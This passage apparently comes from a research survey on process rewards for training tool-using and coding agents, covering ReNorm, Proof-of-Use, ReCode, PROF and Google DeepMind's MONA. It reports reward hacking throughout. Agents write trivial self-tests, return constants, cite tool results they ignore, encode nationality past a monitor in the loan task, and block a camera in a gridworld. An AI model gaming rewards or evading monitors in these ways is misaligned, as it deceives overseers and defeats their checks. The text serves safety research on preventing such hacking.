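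*hacktrace* (2026) found that in code generation, a penalty based on seven literal features of the text still left a cheating rate of 10.5% after 120 training steps. The agent in *Lean4AgenticRL* made fewer tool calls and solved more tasks, so it probably didn't just replace one trick with another, at least within 30 steps. A longer run would give it more time to find gaps in the filter.

The rules can also punish sensible steps. An agent that has just started a server may need to wait before testing it, but the filter flags a command that only waits. The agent can easily avoid this by putting the wait and the test in one command. Unreliable tests are harder to deal with. If a test sometimes fails at random, running it again without changing anything is a good way to find out, but the filter penalises the repeat. Wrongly flagging a step in a completed stage of a successful attempt changes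 its reward from 1.5 to −1. The researchers give error rates for the language models' annotations but not for the six rules, so the number of useful steps that the filter flags is unknown.

Other developers use different criteria. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026), which analyses wasteful behaviour in coding agents, counts a turn as repetition only if it makes exactly the same calls as the previous one, and doesn't treat a failed test as a tool error. *SWE-Lego* similarly keeps steps whose errors came from reproducing a bug or running tests, because an agent often has to make the program fail to understand the bug. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reduces or reverses the credit for repeated and failed tool calls in successful attempts, but leaves the outcome reward unchanged. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a broader rule that penalises repeated calls to the same tool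 within one round. Taken literally, that rule would also penalise an agent for opening three different files at once, though this can be an efficient way to start on a bug.

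## Search and tool-calling agents: tying step scores to the result

A program that can recognise an `echo` command still can't tell whether a search query was a good choice, because there is no reference answer to compare the query with. Its quality depends on what the agent already knows and what the search engine is likely to return. In *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained search agents under these conditions with a method called Principle Process Reward. A language model grades each step, and the method then raises or lowers every grade depending on whether the final answer was right.

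### Grading a search

The agent answers factual questions by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. On each turn it reasons, writes a query and gets three passages back. It has at most two turns for general questions and three for questions that require combining several facts. The outcome reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer exactly and 0 otherwise.

A PRM with 8 billion parameters grades each turn before the final answer. Its instructions list three main principles, which are that the agent should extract the right information from the passages, write a suitable query, and decide correctly whether to search. For each turn, the PRM picks the principles that apply, writes a short analysis, and gives points out of a maximum. The step score is the points divided by that maximum, so four points out of six become 0.67. A turn that breaks the required format scores 0.

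Xu and colleagues trained the PRM on about 2,000 trajectories. Two other language models scored the steps, and the researchers discarded cases where the scores differed by more than 0.4 and reviewed the rest by hand. On a benchmark they built the same way, the PRM's accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 59.0% for the same model before this training. About half of the benchmark's trajectories have good steps, so always giving the same label would score roughly 50%.

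### Shifting the score by the result

Xu and colleagues found that simply combining such scores with the outcome reward made training unstable. Their correction, ReNorm, is

step reward = step score + outcome reward − 1

In its general form, ReNorm subtracts the average step score from the step score and the average outcome from the outcome reward. The researchers assume both averages are about ½, which is where the 1 comes from. The turn that gives the final answer receives only the outcome reward.

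In one of their examples, the agent must say whether King Diamond or Bob Marley is the musician from Europe. The agent searched for the word "query", got an article about a Quaker practice of that name, and still gave the right answer. The PRM gave this search one point out of six. Because the answer was right, the step's reward is 0.17 + 1 − 1 = +0.17. A good search that earned five points would get 0.83 + 0 − 1 = −0.17 if the final answer were wrong.

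| Step score | Reward if the answer is wrong | Reward if the answer is right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Good search, 5 of 6 | −0.17 | +0.83 |
| Weak search, 1 of 6 | −0.83 | +0.17 |

Padding can help a successful attempt but not a failed one, because no step in a failed attempt can earn a positive reward. In another example, the agent's first search returned the answer to a question about a roller coaster. The agent searched again, got the same article, and received full marks for both turns. Under ReNorm, the second search adds a point to the total. The turn limit in the experiments allowed little padding, and a 3-billion-parameter agent settled at one search per question. An agent with a hundred turns would have more opportunity to add redundant searches.

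Training reinforces a step, even one with a positive reward, only if the rewards from that step onward add up to more than a learned prediction of that total. Suppose an agent searches once per question, earns an average step score of 0.65 and answers 40% of questions correctly. Its expected total is 0.4 × 1.65 + 0.6 × (−0.35) = 0.45. The weak search in the successful attempt has a total of 0.17 + 1 = 1.17, so training reinforces it, while the good search in the failed attempt has a total of −0.17, so training discourages it. On a question that the agent nearly always answers correctly, the expected total would be close to 1.65, and training would discourage the weak search too.

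### Where the gains came from

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on seven question sets. Search-R1 and ReSearch are earlier methods that reward the final result but not the individual steps. The table gives the average percentage of exact matches.

| Training method | 3B agent | 7B agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outcome reward, Search-R1 | 32.7 | 37.6 |
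| Outcome reward, ReSearch | 28.5 | 38.1 |
| Step scores from Qwen3-8B | 32.9 | 34.9 |
| Step scores from Qwen3-235B | 33.9 | 34.0 |
| Principle Process Reward | 37.5 | 40.0 |

For the larger agent, the gain came from the three sets of general questions, where it averaged 51.4% against 46.4% for Search-R1. On the four sets that require several facts, it averaged 31.6%, against 31.0% for Search-R1 and 32.7% for ReSearch. This is disappointing, because step scores should help most on those questions. The smaller agent did improve on them, averaging 29.1% against 25.1% for Search-R1.

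The two general-purpose judges did poorly partly because they didn't follow the format. They returned a usable score only 70% to 90% of the time, and the larger one often answered the question instead of grading the step. Some of the trained PRM's advantage may therefore come from reliable formatting, especially since it was only 2.3 points more accurate than the untrained model.

An ablation with the smaller agent shows how much the method of combining the rewards matters. The figures are averages over the three general sets, on which Search-R1 scored 42.9%.

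| Version | Exact matches, % |
|---|---:|
| Full method with ReNorm | 49.1 |
| Step scores added to the final reward | 44.6 |
| Step scores rescaled to the size of the outcome reward | 43.6 |
| Raw step scores on each step | 38.4 |
| PRM without the principles | 35.5 |

Training with raw step scores produced a worse agent than training with the outcome reward alone. Removing the principles hurt performance even more, which suggests that anchoring step scores to the result can't make up for a poor judge. With ReNorm, the result determines the sign of each reward, but the judge's scores alone determine which of two steps in the same attempt gets the higher reward.

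### Searches that make no difference

In the King Diamond example, the agent retrieved an article about Quakers and cited it in the next turn as evidence that the singer was born in Germany. King Diamond is Danish. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this kind of behaviour tool-call hacking. The agent makes well-formed tool calls and gives correct answers, but its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. A reward for correct format and a correct answer is the same whether or not the agent used the evidence.

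Ma and colleagues retrained an existing research agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools. Web search then made up 94.6% of its calls, and reading web pages only 3.2%. The short extracts in the search results might have been enough, so this doesn't prove that the agent ignored its results. In a more direct test, the researchers replaced the text of tool responses with the single word "content". DeepResearcher wrote that it had found the information and carried on. Ma and colleagues describe this as a consistent pattern, but they show only one step and don't report how often it happened.

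Their remedy, also called Proof-of-Use, gives every retrieved document an ID. After each tool call, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and cite the documents it will use. Training then applies three kinds of reward:

- **Citation.** A step earns +1 if its format is valid, the cited documents exist and the citations match the verdict, and −1 otherwise. The reward is the average over the steps.
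- **Sensitivity to evidence.** For one randomly chosen step that the agent called helpful, the method replaces the cited text with irrelevant text. If the agent's probability of answering "yes, helpful" falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the reward is 0.6. For a step that it called unhelpful, the method inserts a relevant-looking passage and rewards a rise in that probability.
- **Answer.** Early in training, this reward depends mainly on whether a judge finds that the cited evidence supports the answer. As the agent's accuracy improves, the weight shifts to whether the answer is correct.

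The final reward is the average of the three rewards. Late in training, a correct answer from memory without any search earns at most about 0.33, while a wrong answer with perfect citations and a sensitivity reward of 0.6 earns at least about 0.53. This ranking is deliberate to the extent that Ma and colleagues want answers that rest on evidence, but it means the process rewards aren't tied to the result. The sensitivity test also measures only the agent's judgment of the documents. An agent could learn to judge them honestly and then ignore them, although the check on whether the evidence supports the answer makes this harder.

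The 7-billion-parameter Proof-of-Use agent averaged 67.4% on seven question sets, as scored by an LLM judge. The retrained DeepResearcher averaged 60.2%, slightly below the 61.8% it had reached with fewer tools. When the researchers added an irrelevant tool to a biomedical test, DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9 to 31.8, while the Proof-of-Use agent's fell from 45.6 to 43.9. The Proof-of-Use agent may have benefited from first imitating trajectories written by GPT-5, but that stage alone produced an average of only 41.9%, so it can't explain the whole result. Counting how many answers stay the same when the evidence is removed would show more clearly whether hacking declined.

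### Successes only, failures only, or agreement

ReNorm uses step scores in both successful and failed attempts. Some researchers use them only in successful attempts, and others only in failed ones.

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, which first appeared as *Posterior-GRPO*, reward reasoning only if it leads to a correct program. Their model isn't an agent, since it writes its reasoning and a program in one response. The reward is

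format reward + outcome reward + (process score if the program passes every test)

A learned reward model gives each attempt a process score between 0 and 1. If the format is valid, a failed attempt receives a total reward of 1 and a successful one receives between 2 and 3. The researchers argue that process scores for incorrect programs are noisy and easy to exploit. When all attempts succeed, the process scores give GRPO a signal it would otherwise lack.

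They tested this by removing the condition. The process score then rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps while performance on programming problems stalled. Weighting the process score by the share of tests passed also did worse than the strict condition. With the condition in place, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 58.5% across the programming tests, compared with 54.9% for training on format and outcome alone. The reward model picked the better reasoning in only 62.6% of pairs in the researchers' own benchmark, where guessing would score 50%.

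*HaPRL* (2026) applies a similar rule to an agent that answers questions about images by searching. It multiplies the outcome reward by the process score, so a correct answer with a process score of 0 gets no more reward than a wrong one. *ReCode* avoids this by always giving a correct program the full outcome reward. Under both rules, process scores don't help when every attempt fails.

*Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* takes the opposite approach. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a 35-billion-parameter agent whose tool-calling training uses process scores only for failures. The process score is the share of items on a checklist that an attempt satisfies. The formula is

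failed attempt: outcome advantage + 0.5 × process advantage

successful attempt: outcome advantage

and the process advantage compares a failure only with other failures. The developers reason that a successful attempt already satisfies the whole checklist, so a process reward would count the same achievement twice. Failures differ in how close they came.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, so each failure has an outcome advantage of −0.58. Five of the failures satisfy one of four checklist items, and the sixth satisfies three. The sixth has a process advantage of +2.24, and adding half of that to its outcome advantage gives −0.58 + 1.12 = +0.54. Training therefore makes this attempt more probable even though it failed, although each success still has a higher advantage, +1.73. Reinforcing a near miss like this is useful if the agent was on the right track, but harmful if the judge ticked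 items that the agent hadn't completed.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that, in mathematics, positive process bonuses for wrong solutions can distort training. It centres the process scores of wrong solutions so that persuasive but wrong reasoning doesn't gain as a group, although the best-rated wrong solutions still gain relative to the others.

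The two opposing rules partly reflect different kinds of process score. A checklist of completed subtasks can't distinguish between two successful attempts, but a score for reasoning quality can. The evidence is stronger for the success-only rule, because *ReCode* compares it directly with alternatives. The 35-billion-parameter agent's training also included imitation, specialist teacher models and distillation, so its benchmark results don't isolate the effect of scoring failures.

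*Beyond Correctness* (2025) keeps process scores out of the reward altogether. Its method, PROF, uses them to select attempts for training, preferring those where the process score and the outcome agree. A correct solution with high step scores is consistent, and so is a wrong solution with low ones. On mathematics problems, the averages were:

| Method | 1.5B model, % | 7B model, % |
|---|---:|---:|
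| Outcome reward alone | 37.2 | 49.9 |
| Outcome reward plus average step score | 35.3 | 47.3 |
| PROF, two versions | 39.6 and 40.2 | 51.7 and 50.6 |

Adding the process scores to the reward did worse than ignoring them, while filtering with them did better. However, if filtering drops wrong solutions with high step scores, training never penalises them. A policy could then learn to write failures that the PRM rates highly, much as Cursor's coding model learned to make invalid tool calls.

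The rules treat the two difficult cases as follows:

| Rule | Failure with good steps | Success with weak steps |
|---|---|---|
| ReNorm | Small negative rewards | Small positive rewards |
| Process score for successes only | Same reward as other failures | Less reward than better successes |
| Process score for failures only | Higher advantage than other failures, sometimes positive | Same advantage as other successes |
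| Filtering by agreement | More likely to be dropped | More likely to be dropped |

*Lean4AgenticRL* decides by the group's success rate instead.

### Mistakes in the check of the result

Anchoring makes training depend more heavily on the check of the final result. Suppose an agent makes two searches that score 0.8 each and gives a correct answer, but words it differently from the reference. Under ReNorm, the total would be 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.6 if the exact-match check accepted the answer, but −0.2 − 0.2 + 0 = −0.4 if it rejected the answer. The check's mistake would therefore change the total by 3, compared with 1 if the outcome were the only reward. Changes in the two step scores could change the total by at most 2.

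Such mistakes may be common. On Natural Questions, which both teams used, Ma and colleagues' agent scored 45.5 for word overlap with the reference answer and 67.2 when an LLM judged its answers. Some of the difference may come from a lenient judge, but exact match is even stricter than word overlap. The errors are also systematic, falling mostly on answers that people can phrase in several ways. An agent may learn to prefer short answers in the expected form, which is harmless, or to avoid good searches that tend to produce longer answers.

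Program tests make errors in both directions too. Fan, Zhang and colleagues found programs that passed by chance despite flawed reasoning, and well-reasoned programs that failed because of details such as a missing import. Under their rule, a program that passes by chance gets the full outcome reward and a share of the process reward, while a well-reasoned program that fails gets credit only for its format.

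Tying step scores to the result can again give credit to lucky steps, which process supervision was meant to prevent. Some luck averages out over many attempts, but the King Diamond case is harder because the agent can answer from memory every time, however bad the search, so the outcome never shows that the search was useless. Under ReNorm, only the gap between a score of 0.17 and a better one counts against the search.

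### Do denser rewards beat the outcome alone?

The studies of anchored or filtered process scores report modest gains of about 2 to 5 points over the outcome-only methods they tested. Naive combinations of the same signals often did worse than using the outcome alone. Two other studies of tool-using agents give even less reason to expect a large benefit from denser rewards.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained agents on TravelPlanner. In this test, an agent searches a database of flights, accommodation and other travel information, then writes an itinerary that has to satisfy common-sense rules and the user's own requirements, such as a budget. The recorded trajectories that the agents first learned from contain about nine tool calls each. Wu and colleagues compared four rewards:

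- The dense reward adds the share of checks that the plan passes, bonuses for passing all the checks of one type, and a bonus for complete success.
- The semi-sparse reward drops the shares and keeps the bonuses.
- The sparse reward is 1 for complete success and 0 otherwise.
- The curriculum starts with the dense reward and moves to the sparse one during training.

All four score the finished plan, so the study tests partial credit for the result, not scores for individual steps. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 test tasks that each agent completed.

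| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Imitation only, before reinforcement learning | 6.9 | 12.2 | 19.7 |
| Dense | 33.1 | 47.0 | 62.8 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 | 48.2 | 58.9 |
| Sparse | 33.8 | 46.6 | 60.9 |
| Curriculum | 34.9 | 49.9 | 57.0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit from the curriculum, that the largest model does best with the dense reward, and that a purely sparse reward is suboptimal. Their results do not firmly support this, because the dense and sparse rewards differ by less than 2 points at every model size, which chance could produce in a test of 1,000 tasks. Training with any of the rewards improved on imitation by far more than that. The sparse reward may have worked well because imitation had already taught the agents to succeed occasionally.

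The choice of reward mattered more on tasks that the agents hadn't trained for. On the seven sets of factual questions, the largest agent averaged 41.9% before reinforcement learning. After training with the dense reward, it averaged 36.7%, the lowest of the four, although this reward had produced the best travel plans. The semi-sparse reward raised the average to 42.9%. Partial credit for travel rules may have taught the agent habits that suited those rules but helped little with other tasks.

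Modecrua and colleagues rewarded individual turns, but their airline agent at first did worse than one trained on outcomes. In their analysis, a lookup earned a reward of +0.3, which gave it an advantage of +0.05 relative to turns in other attempts. Training then added the outcome advantage, bringing the total to −0.65, so the agent was learning to avoid the lookups that the reward was meant to encourage.

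In their remedy, iterative reward calibration, the researchers take a batch of recorded attempts and measure how strongly the presence of each kind of turn correlates with success. They set each kind's reward in proportion to that correlation, or to zero if the correlation is negligible. They then calculate the advantages and check that each has the intended sign. If one doesn't, they adjust the rewards and repeat the process, usually for two or three rounds in all. They also reduced the separate outcome advantage to 30% of its strength and discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per turn. In a simulation on the recorded attempts, these changes removed the remaining sign conflicts.

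The calibration ties step rewards to results across many attempts, whereas ReNorm does so within each attempt. This makes the calibration less sensitive to a single lucky success, but a correlation can understate a step's value. An airline agent has to look up a booking before it can change it correctly, yet lookups earn nothing after calibration. If the agent later began to skip lookups, doing one would start to predict success, and the old rewards would be out of date. Modecrua and colleagues plan to recalculate the rewards automatically during training.

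The recalibrated agent outscored the one trained only on outcomes by 1.5 points, or three conversations out of 200. The researchers attribute most of the original loss to the learning rate, 25% to training effort spent on uninformative turns, and only 5% to advantages with the wrong sign.

The outcome reward seems to have had an unexpected benefit. It produced no training signal on 27.5% of turns, mostly routine lookups and messages that were alike in every attempt, so training could concentrate on the turns where correct and incorrect actions diverged. The original step rewards gave many of the routine turns a signal, and about 25% of the training effort then went into suppressing lookups and changes to records.

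## MONA: approval of each step in place of outcome reward

Anchoring methods such as ReNorm treat the final result as more reliable than the step scores. The safety argument for process supervision, by contrast, is that people should judge the steps because an agent is most likely to game the measure of the final result.

### The safety argument

*Solving Math Word Problems with Process-based and Outcome-based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training on final answers with training on reasoning steps, using the grade-school math problems in GSM8K. The two methods produced similar rates of wrong answers, and training on final answers needed fewer labels. But getting correct reasoning as well required feedback on the reasoning steps. A model can therefore learn to reach right answers through wrong steps. That does little damage in arithmetic, but an agent that handles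 money or runs commands can do harm on the way to a good result.

In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought argue that systems optimised end to end for results may come to game the measures of those results, which could be catastrophic in the long run. They propose dividing work into tasks that people understand and supervising the reasoning directly. In their example, a business adviser trained on returns learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight, while a process-based adviser imitates decisions that look good to a supervisor in advance.

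OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work of Lightman and colleagues, adds that process supervision directly trains a model to write reasoning that people endorse. It presents this as a benefit alongside better accuracy. But Lightman and colleagues didn't test this benefit, because they didn't train a policy against their PRM.

Scoring the steps doesn't remove the incentive to game the result if training still passes later rewards back to earlier steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that the agent then gains most from steps that look good and also lead to a high final reward, even if they lead to it in a way the overseer would reject but doesn't notice.

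### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and the researchers developed it at Google DeepMind. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for step *i* is

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

so a step gets credit for every later reward that it makes possible. With MONA, the credit is only

immediate rewardᵢ + approvalᵢ

Approval is an overseer's forecast of how much a step will help with the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a language model or a research team, and must make the forecast without seeing what the step led to. To train the agent, developers split each recorded attempt into one-step episodes and apply the usual update to each. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only plans whose steps the overseer expects to be useful.

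Because MONA doesn't add up the scores of later steps, it removes one incentive for padding. The agent gains from a useless step only if the overseer rates that step above the useful one the agent could have taken instead.

MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent needs at least two steps to get an undeserved reward. Farquhar and colleagues use a causal diagram to show that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards. Under MONA, the agent has an incentive to control only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. The proof covers only what training rewards, so an agent might still take the steps of a hack for some other reason. MONA also leaves the agent with an incentive to mislead the overseer.

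### Tests that the agent writes for itself

In the first of three experiments, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model gets a programming problem, writes ten tests for it and then writes a program. A fixed copy of the model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for coverage of the problem. The program's reward is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. Because the model was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. They trained on 649 problems, held back 500 for evaluation and repeated each kind of training ten times.

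After about 500 training steps, the agent in ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on programs that returned a constant. It scored well on its own tests but badly on better, held-out tests. The MONA agent earned less measured reward but did better on the held-out tests.

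Both agents received the same rewards. The only difference was whether the program's reward flowed back to the test-writing step. Suppose that ten copies of an easy test and ten varied tests are all correct, and that the agent's program passes every easy test but only 60% of the varied ones. The test score has a weight of 0.1 relative to the program's reward. Ignoring the length penalty and discounting, the test-writing step gets the following credit:

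| Training signal | Easy tests | Varied tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 |
| Score from a PRM that predicts success, with no later rewards | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The second row shows why a one-step horizon isn't enough. A PRM such as AgentPRM learns to score each step from the rewards that followed it. It would score the easy tests higher because they led to success, so an agent trained only on that score would still write them.

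In this example, MONA gives both sets of tests the same credit because the overseer ignores coverage, so it neither teaches the agent to write varied tests nor rewards it for writing easy ones. The variety presumably comes from habits the model had before this training.

### Loan decisions and a hidden clue

The second experiment uses invented loan applications. The agent first summarises an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A language-model monitor penalises any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers designed the data so that cash flow predicts the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality always does. The reward is +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that uses only cash flow averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

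In ordinary training, the agent scored above 0.4, while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent had learned to write summaries that conveyed nationality in a form the monitor missed. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed at about 0.4, which is what cash flow alone allows. The results cover five runs of each method.

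An accident during the research suggests that the monitor did not teach the agent to conceal nationality. In one experiment, the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so that mentioning nationality earned a bonus, and the agent still concealed it. They suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality, which may partly explain the concealment. The outcome reward did teach the agent to use information it was supposed to ignore.

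Farquhar and colleagues also used this task to test approval based on outcomes. Instead of using the monitor's judgement, they had a frozen model read each summary and make the loan decision, and they used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval. The agent received no reward from later steps, but the hack returned because the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality. The frozen model's decision works much like a rollout label, and Farquhar and colleagues rule out such labels, including Math-Shepherd's, as a source of approval.

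### A camera in a gridworld

The third experiment is a game on a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent should push one box into the hole. A camera is pointed at the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole earns 1 point and each move loses 0.01, so the agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both in.

Farquhar and colleagues first computed the best policy for different planning horizons. A one-step agent with accurate approval did the task as intended, while agents that planned further ahead blocked the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but some horizons still gave good performance without hacking. In a version that required more boxes to block the camera, longer horizons remained safe. Outside a game, developers wouldn't know how many steps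 a hack takes, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

The researchers then trained neural networks on the game. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from their published data. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of games and did the intended task in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and did the intended task in 99.9%. In another test, Farquhar and colleagues started from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed this behavior, so MONA doesn't work only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

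These figures come from MONA with an unusually good overseer. The approval came from a policy that already did the task as intended, so the correct behaviour was known before training. Without approval, agents needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all.

### Learned approval

Heath replaced this ideal overseer with a learned one. One classifier estimated the chance that a move belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the intended task in only 11.9% of games.

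Heath attributes the low success rate to too little training. The runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe. The second classifier also needs training examples of the hack, whereas MONA is supposed to work even when the overseer can't recognise the hack.

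A PRM could serve as a learned overseer if its labels came from people who judged each step on what the agent knew at the time. Fan and colleagues' instructions for labelling agent trajectories come close to this. PRM800K's human labels also don't depend on whether later attempts succeed. A PRM can therefore supply approval or pass on outcome incentives, depending on its labels.

An overseer who judges a search before the drawer opens also can't penalise the agent for finding it empty.

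### Pleasing the overseer

MONA does not prevent reward hacks that fit in a single step. In the coding task, the agent can write a program that recognises each test and returns the stored answer. In *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, a post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah report that the agent sometimes did this. The strategy didn't earn the highest reward because such programs are long and the reward penalised length.

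The MONA paper argues that single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and less dangerous, since developers can make the steps small enough to limit the harm from any one of them. This is reasonable for steps with limited, reversible effects, but weaker for an agent that can send an email or delete a file in one command. The argument also assumes that the overseer judges small steps well, and in the household game, a PRM could overrate a step as small as opening a drawer.

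In the discussion of the post, a reader asked whether a computer-using agent would learn actions that look good to its judges but accomplish nothing. Shah replied that an overseer might wrongly approve a click on a restaurant's menu, but would then see the menu and approve going back. He would let the overseer see the immediate effect of each action, but not the later results. That should correct occasional mistakes, but a bias is harder to correct because an overseer who always prefers one more search will approve another search on every turn.

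An agent can also influence the overseer's forecast by explaining its action. Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations but warn that they make single-step hacking more likely. The risk is considerable if the overseer is a language model. In Brown and colleagues' tests, even a false note about an expert's verdict led language-model judges to drop correct conclusions.

### The cost in performance

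Byrnes had criticised essentially the same idea in 2023, in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision" / MONA*, and later added MONA to the title. He accepts that one-step training would avoid reinforcing harmful behaviour that helps with a task and goes unnoticed. He also accepts that the agent would learn to make its proposals look better than they are, though he considers this much less dangerous than learning to seek power.

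His first objection is that an agent could still acquire long-term goals. To predict what the overseer will approve, it needs expectations about the future, and some of the outcomes it predicts might become goals. An agent with such goals could earn good approval scores throughout training and then behave differently in an unfamiliar situation. Farquhar and colleagues also say that MONA offers no guarantee against this, and none of their experiments tests it.

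Byrnes's stronger objection is about usefulness. He imagines that an AI system designing an aircraft proposes asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers the steel in its bolts. The question may be excellent, but an overseer who hasn't followed the design can't tell it from thousands of similar questions that would be useless. The system isn't rewarded for the project's success, so only the overseer's judgement steers it toward the useful question. The overseer could then have to redo much of the project to check one step.

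Steps that gather information are especially hard to judge. If the system proposes to buy a safety standard because it is unsure about a rule, the overseer can't tell whether it is unsure or has only learned that such requests win approval. In the household game, the overseer can read in the transcript which drawers the agent has opened, but the transcript of a long research project may leave out much of the relevant information.

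Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA may reduce performance, because it discourages strategies that people can't understand, whether good or bad. They consider this tradeoff probably worthwhile for strongly superhuman systems, but say it needs more empirical study. They also prove that if the approval equals an expert policy's expected future reward, a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. If the approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, the agent is optimal.

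Both proofs measure performance by the task's own reward. If that reward has a loophole, the best policy exploits it, and approval based on an accurate forecast of that policy's reward would teach the agent to do the same. In the gridworld, the approval came instead from a policy that pushed in only one box. So the proofs show that MONA can match ordinary training, but not that it can do so safely when the reward is flawed.

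The experiments give little evidence of how much performance MONA would sacrifice. The two language-model tasks have only two steps each, and an overseer can easily understand both. Byrnes assumes future systems that learn somewhat as human brains do, and warns that his conclusions may not apply to language models. A test on tasks with dozens of steps, where the overseer knows less than the agent, would be more informative than either the existing experiments or Byrnes's argument.

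### Approval or anchoring

Anchoring uses the final result to correct bad step scores. MONA doesn't use the result to reward earlier steps, because the agent may have influenced how the result is measured. A developer can't fully do both for the same step.

Suppose a developer used ReNorm for the loan task, with an outcome reward of 1 for the rewarded decision and 0 otherwise, and the monitor gave every summary a full score of 1. A summary that conveyed nationality would always lead to the rewarded decision and earn 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. An honest summary would lead to it 70% of the time and earn 1 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.7 on average. Since the monitor scores both equally, the higher reward for concealment would come from anchoring alone.

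The opposite can happen in the household game. Suppose the overseer gives 0.9 to opening another drawer and 0.7 to taking the mug to the microwave. MONA would train the agent to keep opening drawers, however often its attempts failed. Under ReNorm, opening a drawer in a failed attempt earns 0.9 + 0 − 1 = −0.1, and taking the mug to the microwave in a successful one earns 0.7 + 1 − 1 = 0.7.

Bad step scores are the more serious danger when the agent can't influence how the result is checked. For example, a program can check where the mug is, and in many mathematics and coding tasks the developer holds the answers or tests. The known failures in these settings, such as empty commands and solutions that stop after one sentence, mostly come from steps that a scorer overrated. MONA would not correct those scores. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues themselves advised against using MONA for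 the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

Outcome reward is riskier than step approval when the agent's earlier steps can influence the final check and people can judge those steps well. For example, the agent may write its own tests, choose which records a reviewer sees, or be scored by a customer's rating. The case for approval is strongest when a hidden failure would do so much harm that even a rare one is unacceptable. Neither method is safe if the overseer is unreliable and the agent can influence the final check.

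Developers could use outcome reward for some steps and approval for others. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, planning steps receive only the outcome reward, so that the agent doesn't gain by setting itself easy stages. This makes sense because the agent doesn't write the final tests. If it did, outcome reward would encourage it to write easy tests, and the test-writing step would need approval instead.

Developers can also compare an overseer's forecasts with actual results without using those results as rewards. The comparison would reveal an overseer who approves opening too many drawers. But if developers automatically raise the scores of steps that predict success, they bring back the outcome incentive. Modecrua and colleagues' calibration, which sets rewards by their correlation with success, would reward the first step of a hack once that step predicted success. Someone would have to find out why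 a step predicts success before raising its score.
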